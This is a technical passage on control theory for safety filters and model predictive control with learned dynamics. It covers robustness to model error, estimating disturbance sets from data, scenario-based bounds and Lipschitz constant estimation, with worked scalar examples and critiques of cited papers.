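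Their controller also isn't a safety filter. It steers towards a set point, and the proof uses a cost that rises with the distance from that point. It doesn't always give the smallest violation either. In a test with a simulated mass on a spring that started well outside its limits, two controllers that penalised the violation directly reduced it by 5–8%, though at a higher overall cost.

Input-to-state safety is the corresponding property for barrier functions. It allows the safe set to expand by an amount that depends on the disturbance and requires the expanded set to be invariant. Take the earlier convention, in which $h\ge 0$ means safe, and suppose the filter can enforce $\dot h\ge-ah$ for the model while an unmodelled disturbance reduces $\dot h$ by at most $\delta$. Then

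$$\dot h\ge-ah-\delta,$$

and a system that starts safe always keeps $h\ge-\delta/a$. The violation is proportional to the unmodelled part.

For this to work, the filter must also be able to enforce the barrier condition slightly outside the safe set, where the condition requires $h$ to increase. The braking vehicle can't do this, because even in the model, full braking only keeps $h$ constant and can't restore a lost margin. The same problem occurs wherever actuator strength determines the edge of the largest safe set, because the best action there is only just enough to keep the system in the set.

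A smaller safe set leaves some control authority for recovery. In the scalar example, suppose the filter treats $|x|\le 0.8$ as its safe set and still assumes errors up to 0.1, so it steers the predicted state to within 0.7. If the true errors reach $0.1+\delta$, the state stays within $0.8+\delta$ for every $\delta$ up to 0.033. Beyond that, a persistent error can drive the state away without limit. To withstand an excess of 0.05, the safe set must shrink to $|x|\le 0.7$ and the predicted state must stay within 0.6. A filter designed for errors of 0.15 also limits the predicted state to 0.6, so here gradual degradation requires the same restriction on the prediction as a larger assumed bound.

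### Controllers with no robustness at all

Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, found nonlinear MPC controllers that are stable with an exact model but unstable under arbitrarily small disturbances. An earlier paper by the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003), attributes such failures to state constraints, or to terminal constraints combined with short horizons. According to Allan and colleagues, linear MPC with quadratic costs and linear inequality constraints always tolerates at least some small error.

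In these examples, the system can stay strictly inside the region where a plan exists under small disturbances, yet fail to converge to the set point. A safety filter doesn't need convergence while the machine is safe, but a claim that the filter returns the machine to the safe set after a violation is a stability claim and can fail in the same way.

Even a tiny disturbance can prevent a predictive controller from stabilizing the system if the optimal cost is discontinuous. The stability proof shows that the cost falls from the present state to the predicted one, but a jump in cost between the predicted state and the true one can cancel that decrease at every step. Grimm and colleagues showed that a continuous optimal cost or control law prevents this. Soft constraints are valuable partly because they help provide this continuity, and the proofs for both the predictive control barrier function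 and Köhler and Zeilinger's controller establish it.

A jump need not be fatal. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study the system

$$x_1^+=x_1+u,\qquad x_2^+=x_2+u^3,$$

with a controller that must reach the origin in three steps. Its optimal cost jumps along the curve $x_2=x_1^3/9$. After one step, however, the predicted state always lies in a region that stays clear of this curve, and the gap widens with distance from the origin. Close to the origin the gap is small, but so is the jump. Allan and Rawlings prove that the controller tolerates sufficiently small disturbances.

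The scalar safety filter from the first section can lose all its robustness in a simpler way. It assumes an exact model and requires every plan to end within 0.25 of the set point. The predicted next state must allow a plan of $N-1$ steps, but the next problem allows $N$ steps. The extra step gives the filter an unintended margin for error.

| Horizon $N$ | Largest predicted state allowed | Largest state with a plan | Error always tolerated |
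|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.897 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a four-step horizon, the filter tolerates errors of 0.12, although its theorem assumes no error. A longer horizon gives the controller more freedom but removes this margin. With seven or more steps, the filter may approve an action whose predicted state is exactly 1, and any outward error then leaves the filter without a plan.

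Allan and colleagues avoid the problem by softening the state constraints and keeping a terminal region whose controller moves states from its edge into its interior. They prove that, for each bounded range of starting costs, the controller tolerates disturbances up to some size, even if the optimal cost has jumps. As with the theorem for learned models, the proof doesn't give a value for that size.

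### Noticing an exceedance and widening the bound

If the state is measured exactly, the filter can calculate each error one step later by subtracting the prediction from the new state. Didier, Zanelli and colleagues already use this value to construct the next candidate plan, so comparing it with the bound takes almost no extra computation. Measurement error makes the comparison less certain. If each measurement in the scalar example can be wrong by up to 0.02, the calculated error can be wrong by up to 0.044, and only a value above 0.144 proves that the true error exceeded 0.1.

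Widening the bound after a violation can immediately leave the filter without a plan. Suppose the filter detects the error of 0.15 after the first step from 0.9, when the state is 0.93. If it then assumes errors up to 0.15, its safe interval has half-width 0.75 and the state is outside it. If it keeps the old bound, it has a plan, but the plan relies on an assumption that the measured error has already violated. Full correction is the best action in either case, but if the bias persists, the machine still crosses the limit two steps later.

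Widening the bound works if the first large error leaves the state within 0.75. That is certain only if the predicted state was within 0.6, which is the same restriction a filter designed for errors up to 0.15 would have imposed. In ordinary operation, the state may be well inside this range most of the time, in which case the filter can adapt before the error does harm. Adaptive conformal methods automate the adjustment by tracking how often errors exceed the current bound, but they also detect a large error only after it has happened.

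## Estimating a disturbance set from data

A robust proof starts from a disturbance set $W$ but doesn't provide a way to find one. Waszak and Andrisani observe in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation* that most of the robust-control literature simply assumes that the uncertainty model bounds the actual variations.

Designers often estimate the disturbance set from past data. For an engine controller, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) uses the range of historical disturbances in combustion timing and cylinder pressure. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) treats the box around its estimated disturbances as an outer approximation of the true range. But a finite sample usually misses the extremes, so ignoring estimation errors, such a box tends to lie inside the true range.

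### Why data can refute a bound but not confirm it

Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, ask whether a model with bounded noise and bounded model error could have produced the recorded data. The same question can be asked of a filter's error bound.

1. The bound is a claim about every step in a stated region and time span, including future steps.
2. A record contains finitely many residuals (measured differences between the true and the predicted next state).
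3. One residual outside $W$ contradicts the claim.
4. If all residuals lie in $W$, the record fits a machine whose errors always stay in $W$, but it fits equally well a machine whose next error falls outside.
5. To conclude that $W$ is correct, the designer therefore needs a further premise that connects the recorded steps to the others.

Smith and Doyle call "model validation" a misleading term because an experiment can only invalidate a model, and the 1989 conference version of their paper was titled *Model Invalidation*. In *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, Smith and Dullerud say that data consistent with a model "corroborate" it, though a later experiment may still invalidate it.

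Step 3 is also difficult if the model allows for both noise and model error, because either can produce the same residual. Suppose the scalar system produces a residual of 0.12 at $x=0.5$. This could come from noise of 0.12 or from a slope error of 0.24 with no noise. The largest safe interval has half-width 0.9 if the residual is noise, but only 0.68 if it is slope error, because slope error grows with the state. Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments to separate the two effects. Here, a test at $x=0$ would help, because a slope error has no effect there.

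Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, developed tests that work directly on recorded time series. Smith and Dullerud restate one of their conditions. Let the unknown part of the model be a linear system that may change over time, with input $z$, output $v$ and gain at most $\gamma$. Such a system can explain the two records exactly when

$$\sum_{t=0}^{i} v(t)^2\le\gamma^2\sum_{t=0}^{i} z(t)^2\quad\text{for every recorded time } i .$$

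A single violation refutes the claimed gain. For more complicated error sets, Smith and Dullerud's test is only a sufficient condition for refutation, so a model can pass it and still be inconsistent with the data.

Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, calculate two sets from the same record. The optimistic set is the smallest one consistent with the data, and the pessimistic set contains every disturbance sequence consistent with the data. They prove that the optimistic set never shrinks as data arrive. In the scalar example, measurement errors of up to 0.02 can change a calculated error by up to 0.044, as in the previous section, so a calculated error of 0.12 gives an optimistic bound of 0.076 and a pessimistic bound of 0.164. Even the pessimistic set describes only the disturbances during the recorded steps.

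### When engineering knowledge supplies the premise

Physical limits sometimes bound the disturbance at future steps as well as observed ones. A motor has a maximum torque, and a car can't brake harder than its tyres allow. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives wind gusts on aircraft and heat exchange in buildings as examples of disturbances that are bounded in practice.

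However, converting a limit on the wind into a limit on the state error requires a model. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) calculates the radius of its disturbance set from assumed error bounds and a limit on the input, not from observed residuals, so the set is correct if the assumed bounds are.

Physical limits help less with the error of a learned model. They may restrict how far the machine can move in one step, and the designer can restrict the network's predictions to the same range, but the resulting error bound is as wide as that whole range. In the scalar example, a bound of 0.25 still leaves a safe interval of half-width 0.25, but any larger bound leaves none, because a single error could push the state so far from the set point that even full correction couldn't stop further errors from driving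 it outwards.

Other assumptions can also link the data to the disturbance set, such as a limit on how fast the error changes between states, or the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires. A designer can also assume that the true system belongs to a known family of models and discard those that the data contradict. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) applies this idea to models of a patient's blood pressure so that the controller can be less conservative.

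### Set-membership identification

Set-membership identification keeps every model that the data have not ruled out. For a linear system with unknown parameters $\theta$ and with $z_t$ for the state and action together, the remaining set after $T$ steps is

$$\Theta_T=\{\theta:\ x_{t+1}-\theta z_t\in W\ \text{ for } t=0,\dots,T-1\}.$$

Each step adds a condition, so the parameter set never grows. If every disturbance lies in $W$, the true parameters satisfy all the conditions and remain in the set.

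In the scalar example, suppose the designer knows that the slope is between 1.1 and 1.3 and that the noise is at most 0.1 in magnitude. The true slope is 1.25. At $x=0.6$ the filter applies $-0.3$, and noise of 0.07 takes the state to 0.52. The designer can then infer that the slope is at least $(0.52+0.3-0.1)/0.6=1.2$. Next the filter applies $-0.2$, and noise of $-0.09$ takes the state to 0.36, so the slope is at most 1.269. These two steps increase the safe half-width from 0.667 to 0.743.

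If the designer had assumed noise of at most 0.05, the first step would have left only slopes from 1.283 to 1.3, a range that excludes the true slope. The filter would then accept states up to 0.833, although the machine is safe only up to 0.8. The second step would have revealed the mistake, because no slope fits both measurements. But if the noise in that step had been close to zero, the wrong range would have gone undetected.

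Even with a correct $W$, the parameter set shrinks to a point only under further conditions. Li and colleagues assume that the noise is independent from step to step and sometimes comes close to every face of a box-shaped $W$, and that the states and actions vary in all directions. For uniform noise and some other distributions, the size of the set then falls roughly as $1/T$, whereas the usual error bound for least squares falls as $1/\sqrt T$. According to *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019), convergence is also possible with simplified sets that keep a fixed number of faces. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the rates to general convex disturbance sets, and *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives rates for nonlinear systems.

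A noise bound that is too large is safe but limits how precisely the data can determine the model. If the true noise never exceeds 0.05 and the designer assumes a bound of 0.1, the slope remains uncertain by at least 0.083 in each direction, however much data is collected from $|x|\le 0.6$.

Li and colleagues also estimate the noise bound, taking the smallest bound under which some model fits all the data. This estimate never exceeds the true bound, so using it directly could exclude the true parameters. They therefore add a margin that shrinks as data arrive, but the margin's size depends on how often the noise comes close to its limit. In simulations of a Boeing 747's linearised flight dynamics, the estimate without a margin approached the true bound quickly. The noise was drawn independently from a uniform or truncated Gaussian distribution, so it met the assumptions by construction.

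The method also fails if no member of the family describes the machine. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) warns that when a model's form is wrong, calculated uncertainty bounds understate the model's variability. It recommends refitting the model with different input signals, in tests that cover the whole domain of use, and checking whether the results vary as much as predicted.

### The largest of many residuals

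The scenario approach allows a small probability that the model error exceeds the bound. It solves an optimisation problem with constraints from $N$ random samples, then puts an upper limit on the probability that the solution violates the constraint from a new sample. In the simplest case, the error bound is the largest of $N$ independent residuals.

Suppose new errors exceed this bound with a probability above $\epsilon$. Then all $N$ residuals must have fallen in a range that has probability below $1-\epsilon$, and the chance of that is at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$. For this chance to be at most $\beta$, the designer needs

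$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\epsilon)} .$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, this gives 13,809 residuals. At ten steps a second, a machine records that many in 23 minutes.

A robust proof needs the error to stay within the bound at every step. A day at ten steps a second has 864,000 steps, so a certificate that limits the exceedance probability to 0.001 allows up to 864 expected exceedances a day. Averaged over all possible samples, the expected number is about 63. A day has no exceedances only if the largest of all 877,809 residuals, from the sample and the day combined, is one of the 13,809 in the sample. Each residual is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of this is only 1.6%.

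More data reduce the permitted average number of exceedances only slowly. To reduce it to one over a given period of operation, at the same confidence, the designer needs a record 13.8 times as long as that period, or almost 14 years of data for one year of operation.

The confidence of $1-10^{-6}$ applies only to the statement that exceedances are rare, so it can't be used as $p$ in the joint guarantee from the first section, where $p$ is the probability that the bound always holds.

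The count also doesn't measure how large the exceedances are. If the errors are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest of 13,809 is almost exactly 0.1 and the exceedances are negligible. But suppose one step in 100,000 has a gust of 0.15. The record then has an 87% chance of containing no such gust, yet the machine will meet between eight and nine a day on average. If the filter assumes errors of at most 0.1, one such gust can push the machine past its limit, as the previous section showed.

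### Learning-based rigid tube MPC

*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses the scenario approach to learn a disturbance set inside a conservative outer set $W$. The designer must already know $W$, a physical bound that contains all disturbances. The method also requires an exact linear model and a measured state, as tube MPC usually does, and disturbances that are independent draws from one unknown distribution with a convex range.

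The learned set is a shrunken and shifted copy of the outer set,

$$\hat W=(1-\alpha)v\oplus\alpha W,\qquad v\in W,\quad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

A linear program finds the smallest $\alpha$ for which $\hat W$ contains every recorded disturbance. In the scalar example, if the outer set is $|w|\le 0.2$ and the recorded disturbances range from −0.04 to 0.09, the learned set is $[-0.04, 0.09]$, with $\alpha=0.325$, and the half-width of the safe interval rises from 0.5 to 1. Scaling the tube for $W$ by the same $\alpha$ and shifting it gives the tube for $\hat W$, so the controller can update its tube at every step with little computation. When a disturbance falls outside $\hat W$, the set grows to include it.

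The theorem bounds the gap between the learned set and the true one. For a state with $n_x$ components, if the number of samples is at least

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\frac{\mathrm e}{\mathrm e-1}\Big(\ln\frac1\gamma+n_x\Big),$$

then, with confidence $1-\gamma$, a new disturbance falls outside $\hat W$ with probability at most $\epsilon$. The gap is thus a probability, and only the outer set limits how far outside a disturbance can fall. The feasibility result follows directly. If the planning problem has a solution now, then with confidence $1-\gamma$ it has one at the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This covers one step, whereas ordinary recursive feasibility covers all later ones.

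The numerical test simulates one car following another. The disturbance consists of the leading car's acceleration and the errors of both car models. For each sample size, the test ran 300 20-step simulations, each starting near the edge of the set of states from which a plan exists. With 10 initial samples, 84% of the runs met all constraints, and with 100 or more, every run did.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. The paper lists a risk of 8.4% per step for 100 samples at $\gamma=0.005$, but this figure was calculated with $n_x$ inside the logarithm. The theorem's formula gives 11.5% for 100 samples and more than 100% for 10, so 10 samples give no guarantee. A risk of 11.5% per step guarantees only about a 9% chance of 20 steps without an exceedance. The runs did better partly because an exceedance does harm only if the plan has no spare margin.

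With learned sets, the controller with the least data accepts the most extreme starting states, because its samples contain the fewest large disturbances. In this test, near the edge at the same relative position of −14.9, the starting speed was 6.84 with 10 samples and 6.23 with 5,000.

*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, scales each face of the outer set separately. The learned set fits more closely, but the required sample size now depends on the number of faces. With 100 samples and 95% confidence, the permitted risk is 17.4% per step, compared with 7.9% for the single scale factor. All 100 runs at each of three sample sizes stayed feasible. The paper adds that once the learned set contains the true set, a feasible problem remains feasible forever. However, the designer can't tell from the data when this has happened.

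### Data from the controller being certified

Independence is plausible in these simulations because the program draws each disturbance separately. But in traffic, a driver who brakes now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later. If gusts last about five seconds, the 23-minute record contains only about 276 of them. At the same confidence, 276 independent samples certify an exceedance probability of just under 5% per gust. Collecting 13,809 separate gusts would take 19 hours.

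With a learned model, the residuals also depend on where the controller takes the machine. Suppose the scalar model has a slope error of 0.1 and noise of up to 0.1, and a cautious controller collects data within $|x|\le 0.3$. The residuals never exceed 0.13, so a filter that uses this bound accepts states up to 0.85. At 0.85 the error can reach 0.185, and even full correction may leave the state at 0.905. The residuals may fairly represent the errors under the cautious controller, but the new filter allows states where the errors are larger.

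The designer could run the new filter and collect fresh residuals. If these give a different bound, the filter changes again, and so does the distribution of states. A statistical certificate therefore applies only to one fixed combination of controller and filter under the test conditions.

Refuting a bound doesn't have this problem, because a residual outside $W$ contradicts the bound however the data were collected. In *Validation of model sets*, Dullerud and Smith apply invalidation tests to data from feedback systems. Smith and Doyle suggest running such tests during operation to detect faults. Set-membership identification also keeps the true parameters in its estimated set whichever controller produced the data, provided the model form and noise bound are correct. The controller still affects how much the designer learns, because when a filter holds a machine near its set point, the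 data contain little information about the slope. Li and colleagues note that adding small random actions to a robust controller can provide the missing variation.

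## Lipschitz constants of learned dynamics and their estimation

If a model was accurate at one state and its error can't change quickly, it must still be fairly accurate nearby. A limit on how fast the error changes is therefore a premise that can extend a finite record to states that nobody has tested. The Lipschitz constant expresses such a limit. For a function $h$ on a given region, it is the smallest $L$ for which

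$$\|h(p)-h(q)\|\le L\,\|p-q\|$$

for every pair of points $p$ and $q$, where a point consists of a state and an action. The constant depends on the region and on how one measures distance. Changing the unit of a speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour changes the constant, although the machine is the same.

### Three constants that are easily confused

Let $F$ be the function that gives the true next state, $f$ the learned model and $e=F-f$ the model error. Each of these functions has its own Lipschitz constant.

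- $L_F$ limits how far apart the machine's responses to two similar situations can be. With it, a designer can bound the machine's response near a recorded one without any model.
- $L_f$ limits how far apart two predictions can be. The designer can calculate an upper bound from the network's weights, but the predictions may still be wrong.
- $L_e$ limits how fast the model error changes. This constant extends an error measured at one point to other points.

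If the true slope in the scalar example is 1.25 and the model uses 1.2, the Lipschitz constants with respect to the state are $L_F=1.25$, $L_f=1.2$ and $L_e=0.05$. The first two alone imply only that $L_e\le L_F+L_f=2.45$, because one function could rise where the other falls. That bound is 49 times the true value of $L_e$, so a tight bound on the network's constant does not ensure a tight bound on the error's constant.

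The error constant $L_e$ measures how fast the model error can change, not how large it is. A model with a constant bias of 0.15 has $L_e=0$, while an error of $0.01\sin(200x)$ never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude but has $L_e=2$. Training usually minimises the average size of the error and does not control its slope.

### The error bound at a new point

Suppose the error at a recorded point $p_i$ is known. At a new point $p$, adding and subtracting $e(p_i)$ gives

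$$\|e(p)\|\le\|e(p_i)\|+\|e(p)-e(p_i)\|\le\|e(p_i)\|+L_e\,\|p-p_i\| .$$

The model error at a new point is at most the error at a recorded point plus the error's Lipschitz constant $L_e$ times the distance between them. This holds for every recorded point, so the designer can use the one that gives the smallest bound. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, extend this to a single bound for a whole region. If every point in the region is within $b$ of a data point and the largest error at the data points is $e_T$, the error in the region is at most $L_e b+e_T$. They assume a system without noise. With noise of up to $\bar w$ per step, the bound grows by $2\bar w$, because noise can hide up to $\bar w$ of the error at the recorded point and add up to $\bar w$ at the new one.

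The effect on a safety filter is easy to calculate for the scalar system. Suppose there is no noise, dense data show a perfect model for $|x|\le 0.3$, and the error depends only on the state. Beyond the data, the error is then at most $L_e(|x|-0.3)$, and the condition at the edge of a safe interval is

$$1.2r-0.3+L_e(r-0.3)\le r .$$

| Error constant $L_e$ | Half-width of the safe interval |
|---|---|
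| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.41 |

As the assumed constant increases, the interval shrinks towards the 0.3 that the data cover. If the designer assumes a constant of 0.1 but the true one is 0.3, the filter accepts every permitted state, even though beyond 0.78 the model error can be too large for full correction to offset.

The same reasoning works with $L_F$ and no model. Jan-Peter Calliess developed this approach under the name kinky inference. Each recorded response gives an upper and a lower limit on the response at a new point, and the prediction is the midpoint between the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit. Suppose the scalar machine, without noise or control, moved from 0.4 to 0.48 and from 0.6 to 0.72. The next state from 0.5 must then lie between 0.59 and 0.61 if the constant is 1.3, and between 0.52 and 0.68 if it is 2. A constant of 1.1 would put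 the upper limit at 0.59 and the lower limit at 0.61, which is impossible, so $L_F$ must be greater than 1.1.

### How the bound grows along a plan

As in the predictive filter without a tracking controller, each step can multiply the deviation from the plan by a constant $L$ and add a new error. Either $L_f$ or $L_F$ can serve as $L$. The designer can bound $L_f$, but using it requires the error bound to hold at the real state, which is not known exactly during planning. Using $L_F$ requires the error bound to hold only at the planned states, but $L_F$ is a property of the unknown machine.

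In the scalar example, with $L=1.2$ and errors of up to 0.1, the bound reaches about 2.6 after ten steps. With the feedback gain of $-0.7$, the constant falls to 0.5 and the bound stays within 0.2.

With several state variables, the Lipschitz constant may exceed 1 even under good feedback. Suppose each step turns a deviation $(a,b)$ into $(0.5a+b,\ 0.5b)$. Every deviation eventually dies out, but some grow by as much as 21% in the first step, so the constant in the usual Euclidean distance is 1.21. A bound that multiplies by 1.21 at every step grows without limit. The incremental Lyapunov functions used for nonlinear tubes avoid this by measuring distance in a way that suits the system.

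### How much data the bound needs

Covering the domain with data is often the more demanding requirement. Suppose the model error has Lipschitz constant 2 and is zero at every data point, and that it must be at most 0.05 throughout a unit cube. The bound then holds within a distance of 0.025 of each data point. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, each point covers a cube of side 0.05, and covering the unit cube takes $20^d$ points, where $d$ counts both state and action variables.

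For $d=4$ this is 160,000 points, or about 4.4 hours of recording at ten steps a second. For $d=10$ it is about $10^{13}$ points, or more than 30,000 years. Random points are less efficient than a grid. In four dimensions, it takes about two million random points on average to get at least one in each small cube. The error bound is then 0.1, because a point in the corner of its cube may be 0.05 from the opposite side.

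A smoother error requires far fewer sample points. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, two points per dimension are enough, which gives 16 points for $d=4$ and 1,024 for $d=10$. A good model allows this reduction only if the designer can establish that the error's constant is that small.

### Bounding the constant of a network

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard to compute exactly, even though the designer has the complete function. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers with ReLU activations, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and the network is linear within a fixed pattern of active units. The constant is the largest slope over all patterns that some input produces. A network with 20 hidden units can have about a million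 patterns, and one with 100 can have about $10^{30}$. They prove hardness by showing that an algorithm for this problem could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be hard.

The product of the largest singular values of a neural network's weight matrices is an easily computed upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Each matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, and common activations never increase that difference. The bound is exact only if the output of each layer's most stretched direction lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens.

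Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, for which a fine grid search gives nearly the true Lipschitz constant. They compared this value with the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and with a refined bound that treats neighbouring layers together.

| Layers | Product of layer norms | Refined bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
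| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Even the smallest gap in this table is a serious problem for a plan of several steps, because the Lipschitz constant multiplies the bound at every step.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use semidefinite programming (convex optimisation over matrices) in a method called LipSDP. The slope of a common activation always lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by $\Delta s$ and its output by $\Delta\varphi$, then

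$$\Delta\varphi\,(\Delta s-\Delta\varphi)\ge 0 .$$

The program assigns each such inequality a non-negative weight and minimizes the constant that the weighted inequalities together imply. A tighter variant adds inequalities for pairs of units, so the number of variables grows with the square of the number of units. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the tightest version's bound almost matches a simple lower bound on the true constant.

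However, the inequality for pairs is false as stated. It implies that the difference between two units' output changes lies between zero and the difference between their input changes. Suppose one ReLU unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to 0. The outputs change by 1 and 0, a difference of 1, while the inputs change by 1 and 2, a difference of −1. The error can also make the final bound too low. The network $\max(0,x-1)-\max(0,2x)$ has slope −2 between 0 and 1, but the program with the pair inequality certifies a Lipschitz constant of 1. The version with single-unit inequalities is sound but gives looser bounds, so the reported accuracy is not evidence that a certified bound can be that tight.

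A designer can also build the limit into the network, for instance by dividing each layer's matrix by its largest singular value and multiplying the final output by the desired constant. The limit then holds without further proof. But the product of the layer norms overestimates the true constant, so such a network usually varies more slowly than the limit allows and may fit steep parts of the dynamics poorly. For example, two ReLU units can represent the function $x$ as $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$. The function's constant is 1, but the product of the layer norms is 2, so normalising both layers would halve the slope.

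### Estimating the constant of a real machine

The error constant involves the machine, so the designer has to estimate it from measurements. The obvious estimate is the largest slope between any two recorded points:

$$\hat L=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{\|e(p_i)-e(p_j)\|}{\|p_i-p_j\|}.$$

Without noise, $\hat L$ never exceeds the true constant, because the true constant is the least upper bound on the slope over all pairs in the region and the recorded pairs are only some of them. A filter needs an upper bound, so an underestimate can be unsafe. It can't be detected from the data used for the estimate, because $\hat L$ is consistent with every recorded pair by construction.

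Suppose the error is zero up to $x=0.70$, rises linearly to 0.1 at $x=0.72$ and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 5. If we sample 100 states uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the largest slope between any two of them equals 5 only if at least two fall inside the narrow band where the error rises, which has a probability of 26%. With 1,000 states, this is almost certain. A narrower band would require more states, and the band could be arbitrarily narrow. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily high even if the function is almost flat everywhere else.

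Noise can instead make the estimate too high. If two measurements taken 0.01 apart each contain noise of up to 0.1, a flat function can appear to have a slope of 20. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for this by subtracting twice the output noise bound from the numerator and adding twice the input noise bound to the denominator. The corrected value is again at most the true constant. The paper also gives a sample count of $\frac1\epsilon\ln\frac1\delta$, which is 13,816 for $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. This is almost the same as the count for the largest of many residuals in the previous section, and it also limits only how often new samples exceed the estimate, not by how much.

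Getting close to the true constant takes many more samples as the dimension grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point. Two samples must then fall near that point, on opposite sides of it and in nearly the right direction. For $n$ uniform samples, a tolerance $\delta$ and $d$ variables, the probability of failure is at most

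$$3\exp\!\big(-n\,\kappa\,\delta^{\,2d-1}\big),$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the dimension. By this bound, halving the tolerance requires 128 times as many samples for $d=4$ and more than 500,000 times as many for $d=10$.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) estimates the Lipschitz constant by rounding the largest observed slope up to a value on a fixed grid. The rounding lets the estimate reach or exceed the true constant after finitely many random samples, but the designer can't tell from the data when this has happened.

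Wood and Zhang (1996) instead try to predict how much steeper the unobserved pairs could be, using extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. Knuth and colleagues apply this method.

1. Draw many batches of random pairs and record the largest slope in each batch.
2. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the constant.
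3. Test whether the maxima are compatible with the fitted distribution, and stop if they are not.
4. Add a margin based on the standard error of the fit, so that the result exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability $\rho$.

The probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The test in step 3 can reject a bad fit, but passing it doesn't confirm that the fit is good. If no batch samples a steep region, the maxima don't reflect it. The method therefore replaces an assumption about the constant with one about the shape of the distribution's tail. The new assumption may be more plausible for a smooth machine.

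*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that data cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless they include every possible input. It constructs a lower confidence bound at level $1-\alpha$ and suggests raising $\alpha$ to make overestimates more likely. But this bound exceeds the true constant with probability at most $\alpha$, so even a large $\alpha$ doesn't guarantee any minimum probability of a safe overestimate.

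### Contacts and impacts

The dynamics of some machines have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a ball falls at 1 m/s towards a hard floor, the time step is 0.01 s and gravity is negligible over one step. If the ball starts just under 10 mm above the floor, it hits the floor within the step and rebounds at, say, 0.8 m/s. If it starts just over 10 mm above, it is still falling when the step ends. The two final velocities differ by 1.8 m/s, however close the starting heights are. The ratio of this difference to the difference in height is 900,000 per second for heights 0.002 mm apart, and it grows without bound as the heights get closer.

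The dynamics can jump when a foot or gripper makes contact or a wheel hits a kerb. A network with a finite Lipschitz constant can't represent such a jump exactly, so the model error has no finite constant. Collecting more data near the impact only increases the largest observed slope. Simulators that treat contact as a stiff spring have a finite constant, but it may be too large to be useful. A designer can still apply a Lipschitz bound within each mode, such as flight or contact, if a separate argument covers the transitions between them.

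### SafeMPC: Lipschitz terms in a multi-step prediction

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues) uses Lipschitz constants to propagate a learned error bound through the steps of a plan. Its method, SafeMPC, models the system's dynamics, without noise, as a known prior model $h$ plus an unknown error $g$. A Gaussian process predicts $g$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$ at each point. Assuming $g$ is smooth, in the sense that its kernel norm is bounded, the prediction error is at most $\beta\sigma$.

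The difficulty is that after one step the planner no longer knows the exact state, only an ellipsoid that contains it. SafeMPC evaluates the model at the ellipsoid's centre and adds a margin for the other states. If no state in the ellipsoid is further than $\ell$ from the centre and the planned action is fixed, the margin for each state variable is

$$\beta\sigma+L_g\,\ell+\tfrac12L_{\nabla h}\,\ell^2 .$$

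The first term accounts for the error at the centre of the ellipsoid, and the second accounts for how much that error could change across it. The third accounts for the curvature of the prior model, which the method replaces with a linear one. With $\beta\sigma=0.05$, $\ell=0.2$, $L_g=0.1$ and a linear prior model, the margin is 0.07.

A second version also linearises the learned mean $\mu$ and has the margin

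$$\beta(\sigma+L_\sigma\ell)+\tfrac12(L_{\nabla h}+L_{\nabla\mu})\,\ell^2 .$$

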